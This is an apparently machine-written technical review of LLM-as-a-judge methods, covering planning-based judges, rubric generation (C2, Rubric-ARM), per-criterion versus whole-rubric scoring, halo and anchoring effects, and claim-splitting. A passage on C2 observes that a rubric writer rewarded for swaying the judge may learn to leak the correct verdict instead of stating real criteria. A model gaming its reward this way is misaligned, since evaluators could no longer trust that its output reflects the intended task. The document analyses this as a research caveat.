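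During training, the model writes five plans for each instruction and carries out each plan eight times, four times in each answer order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the attempts that reached the right verdict more likely and the others less likely. Two rounds of this training raised the RewardBench accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 84.0% to 93.9%.

A smaller experiment, which used 2,500 mathematics instructions, separates some of the steps.

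| Training of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| Verdicts only | 86.2% |
| Imitating successful plans and reasoning | 86.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 90.5% |

A judge trained to imitate plans and reasoning scored only 0.6 points higher than one trained to give verdicts. Most of the improvement came from contrasting successful attempts with failed ones.

Accuracy also varied with the form of the plan. It was 86.8% with free-form plans, 84.8% with verification questions, and 83.9% when the plan had to be a list of criteria, which was no better than without training. A free-form plan can include a worked answer, which a list of criteria often lacks.

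These gains are larger for correctness than for human preference. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a version of EvalPlanner built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs was 70.2%, compared with 65.7% for the original model, but on PPE's human preference pairs the two were about equal, at 65.6% and 65.9%. Their own 70B judge reached 72.9% on correctness and 66.3% on preferences. Both methods learned from artificial pairs in which one answer was clearly worse, which may teach a judge little about what people like.

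### Branch-and-Rethink

In Branch-and-Rethink, the judge chooses its criteria from a fixed list. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, argue that judges spread their attention over too many qualities and examine none of them closely. Their judge therefore works in two turns:

1. It reads the question and both answers, picks one to three qualities, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer.
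2. It rereads the answers with those notes and gives a verdict. The prompt includes an order of priorities, such as correctness before presentation for technical questions.

Reinforcement learning trains both turns, rewarding a correct final verdict and penalizing breaks in format. Jiao and colleagues trained three simpler versions for comparison. The table gives average accuracy on the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB test sets.

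| Version | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Two turns, no choice of qualities | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| All steps in a single turn | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Full method | 82.6% | 84.2% |

The full method gains about one point over doing the same steps in a single turn. Two turns without choosing qualities did slightly worse than one, so a second look at the answers doesn't explain the gain. Adding a third or fourth turn also lowered accuracy.

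### Most generated rubrics change little

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, first tested whether a trained judge benefits from a rubric written by the model it started from. They trained two small open-weight models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, each on 5,000 pairs from the preference data set UltraFeedback, to reason before giving a verdict. Even without a rubric, the judge is prompted to state its criteria and, where useful, write a reference answer, so the experiments compare a separate rubric with criteria the judge states in its own reasoning.

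The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, the researchers measured

Δ = p(correct answer | pair, rubric) − p(correct answer | pair).

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer. A positive Δ means the rubric moved the judge towards the correct answer.

For both judges, most values of Δ were close to zero. With Tulu3, clearly harmful rubrics far outnumbered clearly helpful ones, while with Qwen3 the two were more balanced. A shift near zero can occur even when the judge used the rubric. After reasoning, the judge may already give its verdict a probability close to 1, so a rubric that supports the same verdict can hardly raise it further.

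### Good and bad rubrics

The second experiment tested whether rubric quality matters. Each model wrote five rubrics per pair, and GPT-5 rated them from 1 to 5. Kawabata and Sugawara counted ratings of 4 or 5 as good and 1 or 2 as bad, and kept 300 pairs that had at least one rubric of each kind.

When a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures, a good rubric includes a question about whether the program stays within that limit. A bad one contradicts itself by requiring a list of results in one question and ruling it out in another.

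| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges responded to what the rubrics contained. Good rubrics raised accuracy by 8 and 14 points, and bad ones lowered it by 11 and 12. A random rubric made no clear difference, since each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points.

However, the gain from good rubrics is an upper estimate, because GPT-5 sorted the rubrics partly by the effect that the experiment then measured. GPT-5 was given both answers when it rated a rubric, and was told to give the top rating only to rubrics that would reliably lead to the correct verdict and the lowest to rubrics that would mislead. A developer who could have GPT-5 select rubrics this way could also have it judge the answers directly.

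### How C2 works

C2 stands for "cooperative yet critical". It trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to assess them critically. Both start from the same small model, and the only labels their training requires are the preferred answers in ordinary preference data.

**Finding helpful and misleading rubrics.** The untrained model first judges a pair without a rubric. Its margin is

m = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer),

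which is positive when it favours the correct answer. The model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each. A rubric counts as helpful if the new margin is positive and higher than the original one. It counts as misleading if the new margin is negative and lower than the original one.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 40% is misleading. One that lowers it to 60% is neither, because the model still favors the correct answer. For each pair, C2 keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one.

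If either kind of rubric is missing, the model tries again, up to five times. This produced both kinds for 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3. Most rubrics change little, but for nearly every pair the model can write one that leads it to the wrong verdict.

**Training the writer.** DPO makes the helpful rubrics more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

**Training the judge.** The judge trains on each pair without a rubric, with the helpful rubric, and with the misleading rubric. When it has a rubric, it must label that rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before giving its verdict. The reward is weighted 60% for a correct verdict, 30% for a correct label and 10% for the right format.

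When C2 judges new answers, the writer produces one rubric and the judge uses it to reach a verdict. If the judge rates the rubric as helpful, C2 keeps the verdict. If not, C2 discards the verdict and runs the judge again without the rubric.

In one example, the user wants a program that splits text into words at commas and spaces. The rubric checks whether the program preserves commas inside words, which is not what the user asked for. The judge rejects the rubric and picks the right answer. In another example, the judge rejects a sensible rubric about heating costs and then picks a short, unsupported answer.

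In earlier work on selective checklists, co-written by Sugawara, the judge used a checklist only when its direct verdicts disagreed with each other. In C2, the judge always reads the rubric first, so the method can correct a mistake the judge would otherwise make every time. But the judge may not be assessing the rubric separately from the answers. Whether it labels the rubric helpful depends on which answer the rubric favours, so it could decide which answer is better and then call the rubric helpful if it favours the same one.

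### Results on four test sets

These are average accuracies on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

| Method | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained judge, self-generated rubric | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Trained judge, rubric from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Rubrics from the untrained model lowered Tulu3's average by 2.2 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.9. C2 gained 3.3 and 3.8 points over the trained judge without a rubric. It matched rubrics from a model four times as large with Qwen3, but closed only about a fifth of the gap with Tulu3. None of these comparisons includes human-written criteria, which did far better than generated ones on *RubricBench*.

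Kawabata and Sugawara also compared C2 with repeated direct judgements, which DnA-Eval and Recursive Rubric Decomposition did not do. On RewardBench, C2 generated about 2.4 times as much text as the trained judge alone, so they gave the trained judge 2.5 votes for each run of C2, with 4 to 32 runs of C2 per pair. C2 stayed 2 to 3 points ahead with Tulu3 and about 2 points ahead with Qwen3. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain its lead on that test set.

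C2's better verdicts also helped in training chat models. After a correction for length, Tulu3 won 25.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 when C2 chose its training examples, compared with 19.0% when the ordinary trained judge chose them. GPT-4o decided these comparisons, so they don't directly measure what people prefer.

### The rubric writer sees both answers

C2's rubric writer reads both answers, then writes an analysis followed by a list of questions. The judge receives the analysis and the questions. Shen and colleagues also show answers to the model that writes the criteria, but their prompt forbids it to repeat those answers. C2's prompt has no such rule, so the writer can pass its own verdict to the judge.

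Some of the published rubrics do this. For a question about making bubble solution, the analysis describes answer B as accurate and answer A as incomplete, with a wrong ingredient. In a mathematics problem where the two answers are 72 and 120, a rubric from the trained writer tests whether the answer gives 72 or an incorrect sum such as 120, so the judge only has to find the answer that contains 72.

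Training may encourage the rubric writer to name the better answer, because C2 rewards it for rubrics that move the judge furthest towards the correct answer, and naming that answer is an effective way to do so. The results with rubrics from Qwen3-32B fit this explanation. Those rubrics raised Tulu3's accuracy on JudgeBench, where one answer is wrong, from 35.8% to 59.2%, almost the 60.1% that the trained Qwen3-8B judge reached by itself. Tulu3 may have been following the larger model's solutions more than applying its criteria.

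The trained writer's rubrics did improve in other ways. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B before training and 80 after, without knowing which were which. The share with only vague questions fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, and the share that missed an important requirement fell from 21.3% to 10.0%. But the share that demanded things the user hadn't asked for rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. They had no category for rubrics that give away a verdict, and they didn't test a writer that sees only the question. Part of C2's gain could therefore come from rubrics that give the judge a second opinion on the answers, which it has learned to accept or reject.

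### Whether a trained judge still needs the rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the trained writer and the trained judge one at a time. Together with the main results, these results allow a comparison on three test sets, which do not include JudgeBench.

| Rubric writer | Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary trained judge | 61.4% | 79.6% |
| Untrained | Ordinary trained judge | 58.6% | 80.5% |
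| Trained | Ordinary trained judge | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | C2 judge | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Trained | C2 judge | 64.5% | 83.5% |

Training the judge to question rubrics helped slightly more than training the writer. Misleading examples were important for both, and without them the averages fell to 60.9% and 80.7%.

The table doesn't show how the C2 judge performs without a rubric. Another experiment suggests that practice with good and bad rubrics made it a better judge even without one. Kawabata and Sugawara gave the judges different mixtures of good and bad rubrics for the 300 hard pairs. When 90% of the rubrics were bad, the ordinary Qwen3 judge scored about 52% and C2 about 70%. Even if C2 was right on every pair with a good rubric, it must have been right on about 67% of those with a bad one, compared with 61% for the ordinary judge with no rubric. Either training had improved C2's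 judgment even without rubrics, or the bad rubrics still contained useful remarks about the answers.

*Beyond Rubrics* makes the missing comparison for Rubric-ARM, a similar system that also has a trained rubric writer and a trained judge. The judge scored 85.5% on RewardBench without the writer's rubrics and 79.4% with them. On RewardBench 2, it scored 62.0% without them and 60.8% with them. Training with rubrics can therefore produce a good judge that is more accurate without them.

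When an untrained Qwen3-8B judge used Rubric-ARM's rubrics on RewardBench 2, its average accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. Safety questions account for the whole fall, with accuracy on them dropping from 69.6% to 41.1%. Accuracy on precise instructions rose from 30.0% to 39.4%. A developer could avoid most of the loss by not using the rubrics for safety questions.

The researchers tried many prompts, including one warning the judge that the rubric was merely a reference written by AI, but the rubrics still misled the judge. C2's prompt has a similar warning, but C2 also trains the judge on rubrics known to mislead.

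*Beyond Rubrics* proposes a different remedy, Eval-Skill, which replaces the rubric for each question with one set of instructions for a whole subject. A language model drafts several ways of judging from 100 labelled cases and keeps the one that works best. On RewardBench 2, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5%, while rubrics the model wrote itself lowered its accuracy to 50.6%. The labelled cases came from the same test set as the questions, so the instructions could also capture that test's conventions. The instructions don't always transfer to other subjects. Those for judging whether answers stay on topic lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 52% to 41%.

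## Judging criteria one at a time or all at once

Branch-Solve-Merge and DnA-Eval call the judge separately for each criterion, but many later methods have it mark a whole checklist in one response. Branch-Solve-Merge agreed with people more often than Plan-and-Solve, which scores all the criteria in one call, but that comparison didn't keep the criteria the same. Isolating the effect of separate calls requires having the same judge apply the same criteria both ways.

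A judge's score on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces the term "rubric interference" for this problem.

### Anchoring and halo

Researchers recommend separate calls mainly because of anchoring and halo effects. Anchoring means that a number seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. When a judge writes several scores in one response, the earlier scores are in its context and can act as anchors for the later ones.

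The halo effect occurs when a general impression of an answer influences its score on every criterion. For example, a marker who enjoys an essay's style may overrate its evidence. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents the judge from anchoring on the other scores, but the judge still sees the whole answer and can form the same general impression each time.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, but they compared GPT-4's scores only with people's, not with its own from separate calls, so a halo effect could also be responsible.

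Their second test is better evidence of anchoring. They moved coherence to different places in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts', using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth, so scoring other qualities first reduced agreement slightly. Stureborg and colleagues advise scoring one quality per call, but they tried their full set of recommendations only on data with a single quality to score, which can't test that advice.

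Earlier scores also influence newer judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.03. In a closer test of one judge on one task, neither having it reason first nor warning it to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect.

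This differs a little from the wheel of fortune result. Once GPT-4.1 was given an earlier score, the size of that score made little difference, so the judge may have been responding to being told that the text had already failed. The earlier score was also for the same text as a whole, and a score on a neighbouring criterion might have less influence.

There is also evidence of a halo effect. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that language models confuse one quality with another. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the four or six criteria in a prompt and concluded that their order can bias a judge even after a correction for the order of the score options.

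These findings have influenced evaluation software. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that scores each criterion in a separate call by default, to reduce halo effects and confusion between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested several other settings, such as adding worked examples and shuffling the score options, but did not compare separate calls with a single call covering all criteria.

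### The same rubrics scored both ways

Rao and Callison-Burch later ran that test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), using Autorubric to compare per-criterion scoring with whole-rubric scoring. In whole-rubric scoring, the judge reads all the criteria at once but still scores each one separately. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper and faster ranges.

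The test covers 1,021 answers, essays and conversations, which require 5,003 criterion scores in total. The material comes from seven public test sets with human labels, which the researchers divided into nine panels. RiceChem and HealthBench have yes/no criteria, and the other panels have mostly graded ones. Each criterion was worded the same way in both modes.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the judge switched from scoring one criterion at a time to scoring the whole rubric at once. Accuracy is the share of scores that exactly match the human label. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

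| Panel | What the judge scores | Criteria per item | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Students' chemistry answers | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench | Chatbots' health advice | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 6 | +5.9* | +6.1* | −1.5 |
| FED-Turn | Single turns of dialogue | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole dialogues | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
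| HelpSteer2 | Assistants' replies | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5* | +2.5 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 3 | −5.3* | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| USR-TC | Dialogue replies on set topics | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC | Dialogue replies in a persona | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Separate calls gave no general advantage. Accuracy differed clearly in only four of the 27 combinations of judge and panel, and whole-rubric scoring was better in two of them:

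- On ELLIPSE, whole-rubric scoring raised Luna's accuracy from 14.1% to about 20%.
- It also raised Gemini's accuracy on ELLIPSE, from 29.8% to about 36%.
- On LFQA, it lowered Luna's accuracy from 71.6% to about 66%.
- On HelpSteer2, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 54.6% to about 50%.

With 27 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such differences. After a correction for this, both gains on ELLIPSE remain significant, but Gemini's loss does not. Luna's loss remains significant in one of the two tests the researchers used. In 16 other combinations, the data rule out a difference of more than about five points.

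Over all nine panels, whole-rubric scoring was 1.5 points better for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Without ELLIPSE, which supplies nearly a third of the scores, the differences are −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2, and none is distinguishable from zero.

The ELLIPSE gains came in large part from less harsh scoring. All three judges marked the essays far too harshly. People put 36.3% of the scores at the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there when scoring each criterion separately. Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low with per-criterion scoring and 1.05 too low with the whole rubric. With the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The two judges that improved were still well below the 51.4% that a human rater achieved against the average of the other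 raters.

The two losses come from panels where accuracy is a poor measure of judging skill. On HelpSteer2, a baseline that predicts the same scores whatever the reply is right 60.0% of the time, more often than Gemini in either mode. On LFQA, a baseline that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer reaches 68.1%, and no judge was significantly more accurate with per-criterion scoring.

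### Different scores, similar accuracy

Many individual scores differ between the two methods, even though their accuracy is similar. Language models are partly random, so Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated some of the whole-rubric requests to see how often a score changes when the request stays the same.

| Share of scores that changed | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-criterion to whole-rubric | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
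| Whole-rubric repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

On the roughly one-tenth of items with repeated requests, switching between judging criteria one at a time and all at once changed more scores than repeating the request did, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. This is consistent with rubric interference. But the switch corrected about as many scores as it made wrong, so a judge that reads the whole rubric scores differently but not clearly less accurately.

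The per-criterion and whole-rubric runs were eight days apart, and the developers could have updated the models in between. That might account for some of the extra changes. The repeat runs were much closer in time to the runs they repeated.

The judges' mistakes were also much the same in both modes. The researchers included Jev, a "decision model" that reads a whole rubric and returns a probability for each permitted score without writing any reasoning. They selected 84 of its most confident mistakes on the graded panels. The language models repeated Jev's wrong score 96.0% of the time with per-criterion scoring and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Independent errors would have matched it about half the time. Separate calls can't correct a mistake that the judge still makes when it sees only one criterion.

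These criteria came from the test sets or from the researchers' versions of them. Generated criteria overlap more and sometimes contradict one another, so interference between them could do more harm.

A judge can also work through the criteria one by one within a single call before it gives an overall mark. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared this with asking for a mark directly and with choosing a degree class first. It combined these three strategies with three levels of rubric detail and three ways of correcting marks that bunch in the middle of the scale, giving 27 prompts. All had the same task instruction, so differences between them couldn't come from a better description of the task. The main finding was that agreement with human markers "is specific to model, prompt and institution".

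### Cost and extra reasoning

Per-criterion scoring took 5,003 requests and whole-rubric scoring 1,021, but the cost rose much less than the number of requests.

| Judge | Per-criterion | Whole-rubric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, including its reasoning. The judge has to explain a score for every criterion in either mode, so scoring them all at once cut this text by only about a third. Providers also charge less for opening text that many requests share, which made the repeated instructions cheaper for Luna and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's cost ratio is less reliable because its requests went through different providers on the two dates. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

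Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more than judging them all in one call, and the difference grows with the number of criteria. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on HealthBench, which has two criteria per item, and 2.47 times as much on FED-Dialogue, which has ten.

More reasoning made little difference to accuracy either. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the per-criterion runs with reasoning effort set to high instead of medium, which raised the cost by 25% for Luna, 33% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini. No judge's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point, and the only panel change that stayed significant after correction was a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on ELLIPSE. DeepSeek's default setting was probably already close to high, so its comparison is a weak test. The researchers didn't try high effort with whole rubrics. They also didn't turn reasoning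 off, so they can't say whether a judge needs to reason at all.

Jev's results suggest that it sometimes doesn't. Jev scored all nine panels for six cents. In 27 comparisons with the language models that judged the whole rubric at once, it was significantly less accurate in three and significantly more accurate in four.

### Halo among twelve essay judges

Judging each criterion in a separate call could make the total score more accurate, even without improving accuracy on individual criteria. Separate calls could make a judge's errors less correlated, and independent errors partly cancel out when the scores are added. Measuring accuracy only on each criterion can miss this benefit.

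In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points for each of five skills. Each judge gave all five marks in a single call and marked every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

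A good essay tends to earn high marks for several skills, so correlated marks don't by themselves show halo. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted mark. If the model predicts 120 for every skill and the judge gives 160 for all five, the residuals are all +40, which suggests that the judge marked from a general impression. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between the residuals for different skills.

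Halo ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Price alone doesn't explain the differences. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the cheap models, had a halo of 0.16, while the mid-priced Nova Pro had 0.38.

Whether the judges show more halo than people depends on the measure. The Portuguese data don't identify individual human markers, so Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained raters of English essays from ASAP, a public collection. After seeing the result, Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English essays and put both sets of scores into one statistical model.

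| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on ASAP set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays and same model, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and same model, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The judges showed somewhat more halo than people in the original comparison, but most showed less when compared on the same essays. The human raters' measured halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the statistical model now included the judges; their marks hadn't changed.

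A likely reason is that the model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's marks. When it includes only human raters, it partly counts an impression that raises all of a rater's marks as quality. Once the AI judges are added, people are a small minority. If a human rater then rates an essay higher than the AI judges do, all of that rater's marks come out above the prediction, which looks like halo even if the rater is right. The second comparison may therefore exaggerate human halo as much as the first understated it. Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

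Comparing a judge with itself avoids most of this problem. Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges mark each skill in a separate call, which took 3,750 calls. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This is the most direct evidence for separate calls, though halo measures only how the marks relate to one another, not how close they are to people's marks.

By a rough calculation, judging each criterion in a separate call could reduce the typical error of an overall score by about 14%. If the errors on five equally weighted criteria each have variance σ² and correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + 4ρ)/5. Reducing ρ from 0.31 to 0.16 lowers this from 0.45σ² to 0.33σ², and the typical error is the square root of the variance. This assumes that halo consists entirely of errors and that separate calls leave the error on each criterion as large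 as before.

Severity was a bigger problem than halo in the scoring of these essays. On the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays an average of 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation with the human scores doesn't reflect such differences, and it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges. But with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders and failed with Amazon's Nova Lite.

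Harsh marking can be corrected by comparing the judge's marks with people's on 100 essays and adding the average difference to the judge's marks. This cut the share of wrongly failed essays to 10%, although 16% were then wrongly passed. Repeating calls doesn't help, because the average of several harsh marks is still harsh. The correction has to be repeated for every new version of a model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points.

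### Splitting the answer instead of the standard

A rubric splits the standard for a good answer into parts. Another approach splits the answer itself into claims and checks each against a trusted source, as FActScore did in 2023 to find factual errors in long texts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches within a single call, so the number of calls can't explain the results.

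The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partly supported. Zhang tried four prompts with the same inputs and a similar amount of instruction:

- **Claim-splitting.** The judge lists the candidate's claims and looks for each one in the reference.
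- **Holistic rubric.** The judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, without listing claims.
- **Reference-splitting.** The judge lists the reference's claims and looks for each one in the candidate.
- **Both.** The judge makes both lists.

The questions come from three existing test sets, 200 from each, with two candidates per question. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

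| Test set and judge | Claim-splitting | Holistic rubric | Reference-splitting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| ASQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
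| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | not tested | not tested |

On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat claim-splitting by 7.25 to 15.5 points, and reference-splitting beat the holistic rubric by 12.5 to 21.25 points. On QAMPARI, the holistic rubric beat claim-splitting by 1.75 to 7 points, and reference-splitting did about as well as the holistic rubric.

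An ASQA question about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution shows why. The reference covers both the amendment's passage by Congress and its ratification, but the candidate gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A list of the candidate's claims has just that one entry, which the reference supports, so the judge concludes that the answer is fully supported. The judge can't detect the omission from that list, but can detect it from a list of the reference's claims, which includes the amendment's passage.

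The accuracy on incomplete answers fits this explanation. With claim-splitting, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete, and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. With reference-splitting, they recognised 87% and 74.5%. Making both lists gave results in between, at 61% and 52%, so listing the candidate's claims seems to have distracted the judges from the omissions.

The holistic rubric mentions completeness, but the main claim-splitting prompt doesn't, so Zhang used 50 ASQA cases to test a claim-splitting prompt that asks for it. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic rubric. Giving the model more room to write didn't close the gap either.

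On TruthfulQA, claim-splitting beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, and a judge that checks claims one at a time will find the contradiction.

Reference-splitting works much like a checklist for one question. Each claim in the reference answer becomes a criterion, and the judge can detect an omission only if the list includes the missing point. On ASQA, the method used 28–29% more text than the holistic rubric, a modest increase for the gain. But it needs a reference answer and treats every claim in it as essential.

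The labels favour reference-splitting for the same reason. Zhang constructed them automatically, without human judgments of the answers. The fully supported candidates are exact copies of the reference, and the partly supported ones contain the first half of the test set's answers. Reference-splitting has the judge make almost exactly the comparison that produced the labels.

To see how much this mattered, Zhang labelled 60 of the cases by hand. The new labels differed from the constructed ones in nine cases, all from ASQA, including the Thirteenth Amendment answer. In each, the candidate answer was correct but incomplete, and Zhang considered it fully supported. The new labels reversed the order of the methods. Claim-splitting now matched the label in 54 or 55 of the 60 cases, depending on the judge, the holistic rubric in 52 or 53, and reference-splitting in 50 to 52. These differences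 are tiny and rest on the opinion of one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts, but they show that the ranking depends on whether an answer has to be complete or only correct.

Zhang also tested answers written by Claude models, pairing each full answer with a shortened version. With all three judges, the holistic rubric matched the labels more often than claim-splitting did (95 to 88, 113 to 76 and 123 to 103 out of 200). Reference-splitting rated only 16–38% of the full answers as complete. However, the labels for both the full and shortened answers are unreliable. Some full answers probably did omit part of the reference, and a quarter of the "shortened" answers had lost nothing because the program that cut them failed.

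## A company's judge: criteria followed by an overall verdict

Once a judge has marked each criterion, either code can merge the marks or the judge can give an overall verdict. Merging the marks with code usually did better in the DnA-Eval experiments, but a test on one company's own requests favored the judge's verdict. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of judging summaries and other generated text. On both tasks, the judge agreed with people more often when it followed its marks with an overall verdict than when a rule merged them. On summaries, though, it agreed with people even more often when it didn't mark the criteria.

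### The requests, the annotators and the criteria

The researchers work at T-Tech, where more than 200 internal applications send requests to language models on the company's own servers. They wanted a single model to take over much of this work, so they needed a way to compare candidates on real requests. Their first judge used the same pairwise prompt for every task, and its agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.62.

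They then divided the requests by task. Classification and information extraction make up about 63% of the traffic and usually have a correct answer, so the judge now compares each answer with a reference. Summarization (about 9%) and content generation (about 5%) have no single correct answer, so the researchers kept pairwise comparison for them and tested whether criteria improve it.

Three annotators labelled each pair independently, and the majority vote became the human label. Tsymboi and colleagues describe the annotators as professionals and domain experts but do not report how many pairs they labelled. The weighted averages in the results imply that about two thirds of the open-ended pairs were summaries, and that fewer than one in ten of all the validation samples were content generation.

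Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a checklist for each request, covering instruction following, completeness, factual correctness and formatting. The process imitates *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which models are given a sample answer when writing criteria, because criteria based on the question alone tend to be generic. RubricHub then merges lists from several models and adds harder criteria based on two strong answers. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check on unusual inputs and running time. Tsymboi and colleagues don't specify which of these steps they kept, but they name only Kimi-K2.5 as the writer, so the checklists may share its blind spots.

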